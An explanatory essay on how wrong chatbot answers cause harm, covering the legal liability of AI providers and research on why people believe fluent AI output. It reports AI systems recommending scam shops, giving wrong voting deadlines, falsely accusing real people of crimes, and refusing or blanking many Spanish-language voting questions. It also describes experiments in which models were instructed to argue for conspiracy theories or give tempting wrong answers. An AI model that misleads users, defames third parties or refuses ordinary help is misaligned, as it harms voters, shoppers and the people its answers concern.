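In November 2026 the company Podqi reported how ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about 151 brands, such as which websites sell the brand and whether it ships abroad. The test covered 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4% (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). These sites impersonated real shops, traded under the names of shops that had closed or sold knockoffs. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed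 it without comment and 9% warned against it. If each chatbot gave a third of the answers, about one answer in twenty recommended a risky site.

Whoever runs a fake shop intends to deceive, even if the chatbot's maker doesn't. Small brands were the most exposed, probably because, as with odd questions, there are few good pages for the system to find.

Wrong answers can also keep people from voting. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools with questions that people type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's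 answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In an example from Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them could have registered too late.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*).

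In the same test, 32% of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal doesn't mislead anyone, but a voter who can't find a deadline may still miss it.

Neither test shows how many people lost money or a vote. Some shoppers will have noticed that a site looked wrong, and some voters will have checked with their local election office.

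Medical errors could do much worse damage. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit in which five popular chatbots gave poor answers to about half the questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. But the researchers deliberately picked fields already prone to misinformation, as BMJ Future Health (2026) notes, so the rate for everyday health questions may well be lower. The chatbots tested are also nearly two years out of date.

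A randomized study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), comes closer to measuring harm. It gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they did no better than the other group at naming a condition or choosing what to do. So a model that can produce the right answer on its own can still fail to convey it to a user. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and the participants were not actually ill.

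### People the answer is about

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Mark Lemley, a law professor who co-wrote the paper, had misappropriated trade secrets and that a court had found him liable. He has written academic articles about trade secrets, which may be why the model connected him with stealing them. The model was guessing, as it might guess an obscure person's birthday, but a false accusation is much more likely than a wrong birthday to make someone lose a job.

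The first major US lawsuit over such an answer came from Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced an invented summary accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl, the only person known to have read the accusation, sat on the foundation's board. He was suspicious from the start and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

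According to AI Standard of Care's *AI Defamation and Hallucination Liability*, Google's AI Overviews stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in the state, for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. Wolf River says that customers believed the claim and mentioned it when they backed out, and that it lost a $150,000 contract and another $174,000 in projects. The company sued Google in March 2025.

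An AI answer can defame someone by combining true facts about different people. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, merged the biography of Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran and aerospace educator, with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. A reader who checked the conviction would have found that it was real.

Unlike Moffatt, people in this position didn't ask the question and may never see the answer. Another user who types the same question may also get a different answer. Wolf River could trace its losses because customers told it why they were leaving, but a job applicant whom an employer rejects without explanation would probably never find out about the answer.

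### Everyone else

Some errors are too small to injure any one person but still mislead many people in the same way. Suppose a million students ask a chatbot why the Roman Empire fell, and it presents one disputed explanation as if historians agreed on it. No student could claim damages, and most would pass their exams. But a million people would now share the same oversimplified view, and some would pass it on to others in their own writing.

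In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They think subtle errors are a greater risk than obvious hallucinations, because experts as well as laypeople can miss them. The harm is cumulative, with shared knowledge getting worse and more uniform over time.

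The uniformity seems to me the more distinctive worry. Newspapers and textbooks also contain errors, but different ones, so a reader who compares two of them has some chance of noticing. If most people ask the same few chatbots, they have fewer different answers to compare.

Wrong answers have gotten into shared sources in documented cases. In December 2022 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because they looked plausible and misled programmers. In 2023 a New York court sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. People caught both problems quickly, but careless speech is supposed to be the kind they don't catch, and Wachter and colleagues accept that its long-term harms are hard to measure. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown how much damage it has done.

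### The argument for responsibility without intent

The case for holding companies responsible doesn't require a chatbot to have intentions, or a company to have bad ones. It goes roughly like this:

1. A false belief can harm whoever acts on it, or whomever it is about, whatever its source meant.
2. The company that provides a chatbot can foresee that some of its answers will be false and that people will act on them.
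3. The law already holds people liable for harm that they cause through carelessness.
4. So a provider can be liable for harm from an answer that nobody meant to be misleading.

I think the argument is sound, but the word "can" in its conclusion matters because the premises don't establish that a provider *was* careless in any given case. A claimant still has to show that the provider failed to take a reasonable step that was available to it.

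Whether a false answer left someone worse off depends on what would have happened without it. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that research on chatbots often gets this comparison wrong. For example, one well-known study found that people who talked through a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But in one of the study's experiments, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behavior as morally unacceptable. Few people have a friend who would judge them that way, and a sympathetic spouse might flatter them more than the sycophantic chatbot does.

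Tappin describes two experiments in which people explored US crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, searched the web themselves, or did neither. ChatGPT users ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did neither, and their beliefs were about as accurate as those of people who searched. A later British study found the same pattern with more topics and newer chatbots. When researchers compared chatbots with material written by experts, the results were mixed, and the chatbots sometimes did worse.

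This objection is strong against anyone who adds up wrong answers and calls the total "harm", but much weaker against compensating a particular person. A doctor who cures most of her patients still owes something to the one she carelessly injures. When courts set damages, they already ask what would have happened otherwise. If the chatbot had told Moffatt the real policy, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying, and the award was roughly the difference between that fare and the one Moffatt paid. A voter who would otherwise have gone to the official website lost her vote because of the chatbot's wrong deadline, but one who would never have looked up the deadline may have lost nothing.

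Tappin's point is even weaker for people like the owners of Wolf River, because customers are unlikely to read about a nonexistent lawsuit anywhere else. The alternative is harder to judge for careless speech, because it is a world in which hardly anyone uses chatbots, which nobody can observe. Tappin notes that widespread use can itself change the alternatives, since the friend you would have called may now be busy talking to a chatbot.

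**Whether companies can foresee the errors.** Some philosophers think that learning machines create "responsibility gaps", in which people look for someone to hold responsible and nobody fits. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* traces the idea to an example by Andreas Matthias. An elevator that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. It seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, which could neither control nor predict what the elevator did that day.

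OpenAI could predict that ChatGPT would falsely accuse somebody, even though nobody there could have predicted that it would accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement. A company that sells millions of answers can measure roughly how often such errors happen, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. Companies can also foresee that people will rely on the answers. *Can you trust AI?*, by the British consumer organization Which?, reports that about one in five respondents always or often rely on AI for medical advice, and one in six for financial advice.

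Löhr is interested in a different gap, which compensation doesn't close. If I tell you the bank is open on Sunday, I owe it to you in particular that this is true, and you can demand an apology if it isn't. Löhr argues that when a chatbot tells you the same thing, treating it as a stand-in for its owner doesn't explain who owes you that. He prefers to broaden the idea of responsibility to include the chatbot itself. This may describe how people talk to chatbots well, but it doesn't help anyone who has lost $650, because a chatbot has no money to repay them.

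**What counts as careless.** Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. According to the ABA Journal, the judge, Tracie Cason, replied that a publisher isn't negligent simply because it knows it can make a mistake. That must be right, because every newspaper knows it will print some errors, and by the lawyer's standard every newspaper would be negligent.

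Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who praised the company's efforts. Later claimants may have more evidence, because leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. A claimant could argue that a company chose a model that guesses when it could have chosen one that declines to answer. The company could answer that its model also gets more questions right, and that tests of exam-style facts are weak evidence about false accusations. Goldman adds that comparing companies is difficult because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it.

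OpenAI's terms require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy", as the think tank AEI notes, and most chatbots display a shorter warning. These warnings tell users not to rely on the answers, but they also show that the companies foresaw the errors.

Warnings also compete with the company's own advertising. Wachter and colleagues compare the two for several products. On its page for the Bing chatbot in 2023, Microsoft invited people to "Get an actual answer", but also warned that responses could sound convincing and still be inaccurate. It seems unreasonable to let a company encourage trust in one sentence and disown it in another. The legal weight of warnings should also depend on how much they change what people believe, which is a separate, empirical question.

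A disclaimer is weakest when an error harms a third party. Moffatt could have read one, but Wolf River never agreed to any terms, and a customer who remembers a warning about mistakes may still choose another contractor to be safe.

**The user's duty to check.** Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of Air Canada's website against another, but Cason thought a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. These views are compatible because the users' situations differed. Air Canada was answering a question about its own fares, on which it is the authority, and Moffatt had no sign that anything was wrong. Riehl had seen repeated warnings, knew that ChatGPT made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

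The amount of checking expected of users should also depend on how hard the checking is and how much is at stake. Looking up a registration deadline takes a minute. Checking a summary of the medical literature may take longer than reading the literature, and a user who could do that easily might not have needed the chatbot. Someone who passes an answer on has a stronger duty to check it, because other people suffer if it is wrong. The New York lawyer should have looked up the cases, regardless of what OpenAI should have done.

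### Where the law stands in late 2026

No general rule has emerged. Moffatt's case is a small-claims decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. In Walters's case, the Georgia court gave three independent reasons in May 2025 for ruling in OpenAI's favor: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had no recoverable damages. Because the claim was weak in so many ways, the ruling offers little guidance on a stronger one. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the real test to come from cases in which people relied on the answer or spread it widely. She also doubts that disclaimers will keep their weight as people come to trust chatbots more.

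Under American law, one part of the third premise is false for some claimants. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence. The court treated Walters as a public figure and found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users ruled out actual malice.

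This gives companies a reason to act on complaints, since it is harder to claim ignorance of an error after somebody has pointed it out. The activist Robby Starbuck complained to Meta in August 2024 that its chatbot was falsely linking him to the Capitol riot. By the time he sued in April 2025, the chatbot was making new false claims about him. Meta apologized and settled that August. He has also sued Google, whose attempt to have the case dismissed failed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling allows the case to continue but does not find Google liable.

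Another open question in the US is whether AI answers are covered by Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The law usually protects a search engine that links to a defamatory page and probably doesn't protect a chatbot that writes a new sentence, but many systems quote some text and paraphrase the rest. Henderson and colleagues argue that the answer depends on these technical details. They oppose both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward companies for investing in specific safeguards. I think one danger is that a rule protecting only direct quotation would favor a system that copies the joke about bees in computers word for word over one that tries to work out whether it is true.

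A Munich court has gone furthest in holding a company responsible for AI answers. In June 2026 it ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words, so Google is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). If a summary is the company's own statement, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the pages the summary draws on. The same reasoning could apply to every product that answers questions this way. But Google is challenging the ruling, so it may not last (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*).

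In England and Wales, a defamation claimant has to show serious harm to reputation. Tedone thinks this would be difficult if the only person who saw the answer didn't believe it. English courts haven't settled who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a chatbot's statement.

Claimants in Europe have also tried data protection law. ChatGPT falsely said that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, had murdered two of his children. The advocacy group noyb filed a complaint, arguing that companies must keep personal data accurate. Such a complaint avoids some of the difficulties of a defamation claim because it concerns the accuracy of the data rather than lost reputation or anyone's state of mind.

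The EU's AI Act prohibits some "manipulative or deceptive techniques" that lead people to make significantly harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made. According to Tappin, the ban can apply even without intent, but neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. As of mid-2026, he knew of no major enforcement case.

These laws do little about careless speech because they mostly require an identifiable victim or serious harm to an individual. Wachter and colleagues looked for a duty to tell the truth in EU law and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions, sectors and public institutions. They propose a new duty, not yet law, for companies that provide language models, including general-purpose ones. Companies would have to minimize careless speech, align their models with the truth through open and democratic processes, and draw on a plural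 and representative range of sources. The proposal builds partly on an earlier ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

Somebody would have to decide what is true, and a government with that power could use it against answers it dislikes. Requiring an open process is meant to guard against this, though it's hard to say how well it would work under a government that wanted to abuse it. The duty would be much easier to enforce for some questions than for others. A regulator could check whether a chatbot gives the right registration deadline in every state. But it would take historians to judge whether its account of the fall of Rome represents enough schools of thought, and they disagree with each other.

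## Why fluent and conversational answers are believed

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in each message and turned the user's words into a question. If a woman typed that she was unhappy, it might ask, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" The program had no information about unhappiness beyond such rules, but people began to feel that it understood them, including some who knew how simple it was.

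Weizenbaum later wrote that brief use of ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect. "Delusional" was probably too strong. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would make the program talk nonsense, and she thought they wanted to keep up the illusion. If she was right, they probably knew, at least in part, that the program didn't understand them.

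ELIZA made almost no claims about the world, so its users could be wrong about the program without picking up any other false belief. Modern chatbots make claims all the time. A user may see a mind in the chatbot, rate it as credible, or believe a particular claim it makes, and none of these guarantees the others. For example, a user may think of a chatbot as a friend and still check everything it writes about medicine.

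Someone who can't check a claim has to rely on other signs, such as how well the speaker explains it. A tax adviser who explains a deduction smoothly and in the right terms has probably studied the subject, because it is hard to talk like that otherwise. A language model can write just as smoothly about a deduction that doesn't exist. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

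### Belief by default, or vigilance

Psychologists disagree about how readily people believe what they read. On one view, which Daniel Gilbert traced to Spinoza, understanding a statement involves believing it, and rejecting it is a second step that takes attention and may never happen.

In 1993 Gilbert and two colleagues had people read crime reports and recommend prison terms. Some statements appeared in red, which the readers knew meant false. Some readers were also distracted by having to watch for a particular digit on the screen. They recommended terms nearly twice as long when the false statements made the crime sound worse as when they made it sound milder. The false statements made little difference to readers who could concentrate.

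In 2005, however, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found that distraction did not have this effect when it was informative to learn that a statement was false. So people may not believe everything by default, even if they sometimes lose track of what they have rejected.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues nearly the opposite in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If people believed whatever they heard, he says, others would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and they would stop listening. Since people do listen to each other, they must have ways to tell good information from bad. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the source is competent and means well. Mercier thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting true claims than by accepting false ones.

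In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe the view that strong arguments move people more than weak ones, which may partly explain why mass persuasion is so difficult.

Both views predict that people will believe a wrong date in an otherwise sensible answer, but they differ over errors that the reader could catch. If belief is the default, a busy reader will believe claims she knows enough to reject, and a warning will do little unless she stops to think about it. If Mercier is right, she will reject claims that clash with what she knows, and being tired or distracted should make her more stubborn rather than more gullible.

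Mercier's view is also compatible with vigilant people believing false text. The checks he describes work on human speakers, who may be ignorant or may want something. A chatbot has no obvious reason to lie and sounds competent on almost every subject, so a reader can apply these checks and still accept its mistakes. Trusting it may even be reasonable if it has usually been right before.

### Fluency, confidence and apparent expertise

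Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people take something in. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", printed in colors that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often, although the color had no bearing on whether they were true. The habit makes some sense, because claims that people have met before are also easier to take in, and many of those are true.

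Chatbots write grammatical, well-organized text that is easy to take in and addresses exactly what the user asked, which politicians, for example, often don't do. *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment with 520 audience questions from the BBC debate program *Question Time*. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer each question in the role of the public figure who had originally answered it, then showed real and generated answers to a representative sample of 948 British adults. The participants, who did not know that any were computer-generated, rated the generated answers as more coherent, more relevant and more authentic, meaning more likely to be what the person had really said.

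About half the time, participants felt that the real and generated answers conveyed different messages. The researchers examined some of these pairs closely, and in about 26% of them the model had taken an entirely different position from the real speaker. A good style can therefore mislead people about who said something. But the participants were not judging whether the answers were true, and the comparison was slightly unfair to the humans, who had spoken live and under pressure.

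The human speakers also used more phrases such as "I think" and "in my opinion", which can help a listener judge how sure the speaker is. Chatbots may sound sure whether or not they are right. In the February 2025 audit in which five chatbots gave poor answers to about half of the health questions, the answers were consistently confident and carried few caveats, according to Medical Brief. A confident tone is evidence that an answer is right only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones, but readers may well take it as a sign of knowledge even when every answer has it.

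A source's apparent expertise also matters, but seemingly less than one might expect. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people found health advice more credible from human nurses than from AI, but that the nature of the advice often mattered more than its source. People tended to find intuitive advice credible, which fits Mercier's view that people compare a claim with what they already believe. This also means that people are fairly likely to believe a false answer that sounds like common sense, and may reject a true one that surprises them.

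These findings don't show whether fluent writing can make readers who know the subject miss errors. Researchers could test this by giving such readers a fluent and a clumsy version of the same text, with the same errors in both. If readers missed more errors in the fluent version, the style would be the cause. If they missed just as many in the clumsy version, they probably weren't paying much attention to either.

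Psychologists have known for decades that people can fail to use what they know. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The question sounds right, and the wrong name is similar enough to go unnoticed. This is a problem for Mercier because these people had the knowledge to catch the error, though missing it doesn't mean they believed Moses built the ark. He could reply that the answer matters little to them, and that they would read more carefully if an error could harm them. That may be true of a legal contract. But people also ask chatbots about many things that seem unimportant at the time, and they can't look hard for errors in every answer.

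### Signs of a mind

ELIZA seemed to be listening to its users. Its replies were short and often clumsy, so its effect on them can't have come mainly from good prose. Modern chatbots are much better at seeming to listen, and many people trust a listener more than someone who recites information.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust a chatbot that gives them false health advice. The 477 American adults who took part thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a set of samples and received a reply that included misinformation (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

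*Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, describes the two versions of the assistant, Aida. The chatty version greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if it were typing. The plain version did none of this but otherwise followed the same prepared script. Both showed the false claims on the screen for about eight seconds.

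People trusted the chatty version of Aida more. Liao and Sundar explain this by the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines, compared with humans, are mechanistic, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. Someone who thinks this way may doubt health advice from a machine, because good advice seems to require judgment. The chatty version made people think this way less, and this went along with greater trust. It did not make Aida seem more accurate or objective, so the small talk seems to have raised trust only by removing a reason for doubt.

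This is good evidence that manner affects trust, because the researchers decided which version each person saw. It is less certain that the heuristic explains the effect, because the researchers only measured the heuristic and trust, and something else about the chatty version might have changed both. The participants rated the assistant and the credibility of its answers. Liao says that people trust the ginger claim more when a very conversational AI makes it than when the plain version does, but it doesn't follow that many of them would choose ginger over chemotherapy.

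People also form ideas about chatbots from what others tell them. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch one of the videos or none. The participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

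The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings for emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15 and for cognitive ones from 4.47 to 5.00, while ratings for bodily capacities stayed close to 1. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The effect was modest, though, and even after the companion video, the typical viewer rated a chatbot's emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

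Seeing more of a mind in chatbots did not make people trust them more. On another seven-point scale, those who saw the companion video rated their trust in language models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 for those who saw the tool video. The other two groups fell in between. This makes sense, since people can enjoy a friend's company without trusting that friend's advice on a subject like taxes.

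The result seems to conflict with Liao and Sundar's, but the two experiments changed different things. Aida behaved like a person during the conversation, whereas the companion video told people in general terms that chatbots can be like persons. A chatbot's friendly manner could make someone less cautious even if hearing about it doesn't.

### Believing a particular claim

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 604 people, that came closer to measuring belief. Some participants first watched a video. All of them then answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. For each question they saw a reply of about 100 words from a fictitious language model called Theta. Each reply was either right or wrong, and either consistent or self-contradictory. One self-contradictory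 reply stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time. This overstates how much they relied on it, because someone who ignored Theta and guessed would have agreed with it about half the time. Participants did not manage to tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, agreeing with 71% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that some participants already held the same mistaken beliefs.

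People did notice contradictions. Agreement was 85% when a reply was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Mercier's view predicts this pattern fairly well, because people caught the faults they could see and missed the ones that required knowledge they didn't have. But noticing contradictions offers little protection against a good chatbot, because its answer can be entirely wrong without contradicting itself.

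The companion video made no significant difference to how often people agreed with Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups. People who had seen the machine video were somewhat more careful with self-contradictory replies, and agreed with 57% of them. Presenting a chatbot as a companion affected the mental capacities people attributed to it, but had no clear effect on whether they accepted its answers to questions like these. The questions were trivia, the system was unfamiliar, and the video ended before people started. The result might be different for someone who has confided in the same chatbot for months.

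Experiments that vary a chatbot's manner have given mixed results. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that warmth made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had access to fact-checking tools. This supports Liao and Sundar with a more direct measure of belief, because it recorded agreement with wrong answers rather than ratings of the chatbot. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and report that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Politeness differs from warmth and may leave people more room to disagree, though this is only a guess. Given both results, it would be unwise to assume that every pleasant trait makes people gullible.

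Chatbots can also change people's minds without being mistaken for humans. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other questionable ideas whether people thought it was a machine or a person. The most obvious explanation is that the chatbot's arguments persuaded them.

However, a chatbot can also produce bad arguments fluently. In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theory, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Compared with people who heard the case against the theory, those who heard the case for it rated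 the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI.

Somebody did intend to mislead in this experiment, but the participants didn't know that, so it still shows how people respond to a well-made case for something false. They seem to have been vigilant in Mercier's sense, because they listened to reasons, but they had no way of knowing which reasons were invented. The truth had some advantage, since arguing against a theory produced more of the large changes in belief. The ratings were clearly a poor guide to accuracy, because people rated the model that misled them higher.

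AI errors can even distort people's memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which a chatbot included small pieces of misinformation in a conversation. Afterwards, people had more false memories and fewer correct ones. Asking them how much they trusted the chatbot would not have revealed this effect.

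### Who checks

Liao and Sundar also tested whether a tool for checking answers would reduce trust in false ones. One group had no tool, and a second saw only a cue. McVerry describes the cue as a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and Век as a button that didn't work. A third group had to click a button and check the information before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click.

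The cue alone made almost no difference. People who checked found the information much less credible, and this went along with less trust in the assistant. The required check is better evidence than the optional one, because people who chose to click may have been more skeptical from the start. The experiment tested checks only on false information, so it can't show whether checking would raise trust in a correct answer.

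When people had the choice, 61 out of 122 checked the claim. The other half moved on, although they had just read health advice from an assistant they had never used. On the default view, they didn't check because doubting takes effort and nothing forced them to make it. But some may have found the claim too absurd to need checking, and we can't distinguish them from those who believed it by counting clicks.

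Yazan and colleagues found that users' own characteristics also drove whether they checked a chatbot's answers, with some people always checking and others never doing so.

People probably check claims less often outside experiments, where there is often no button next to the claim. In Yun and Bickmore's (2025) survey, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information said they had cross-checked it. That rate was lower than for information from search engines or health websites, though respondents were also less likely to follow the chatbots' advice.

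## How often people follow wrong answers

Someone who never checks a chatbot's answers can still do well if the chatbot is usually right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Ann accepts every answer, so she also gets 80 right. Ben rejects half of the answers, but he can't tell which ones are wrong, so he rejects 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones. If he leaves those questions blank, he has 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If he answers them himself and gets half of them right, he has 65 right answers, still fewer than Ann.

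Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI advice. Suppose Ann accepts every answer an AI gives, including 20 wrong ones, while Ben accepts only 10 of the wrong answers but also rejects 40 correct ones. Ben would look like the better judge in an experiment that counted only the wrong answers people accept. But his caution leaves him better off than Ann only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. In that case, he would do even better by ignoring the AI.

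Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how often the source is right. A person with calibrated trust would rely on this AI more than on one that gets only 50 questions right. But she still wouldn't know which 20 of this AI's answers are wrong, so she would follow some of them.

People can also follow a chatbot's answer while doubting it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, an action that researchers can observe.

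### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow right and wrong answers from the same chatbot. They used puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

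In the first of three studies, 359 people tried to solve seven such puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

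People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the chatbot was right and about 32% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in the share of puzzles solved, from 46% to 32%, is a better measure, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. The chatbot's right answers raised that share by 25 percentage points, while its wrong answers lowered it by 14. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it.

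Shaw and Nave call this behavior "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces one's own judgment. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for the arithmetic while still working out what to calculate. The first study can't fully separate surrender from honest persuasion because it recorded people's answers but not their thoughts. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was convinced would have given the same answer as someone who barely read it.

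In the third study, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned at once whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% in the other group. But they followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% compared with 88%, so they were more discerning, not just more suspicious. Some people can evidently catch these errors but don't bother to. Because the researchers introduced the payment and the feedback together, we can't tell which mattered more.

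In the second study, people solved fewer puzzles when they had only 30 seconds for each, but the time limit didn't clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a humanlike manner causes cognitive surrender.

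### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also suspend judgment by declining to answer when they don't know enough. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Few people write about such details online, so a language model is likely to guess. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. One of its answers was that Monica drives a Fiat 500, but she drives a Toyota Aygo. Participants could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". A hesitant guess such as "green?"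 counted as an answer.

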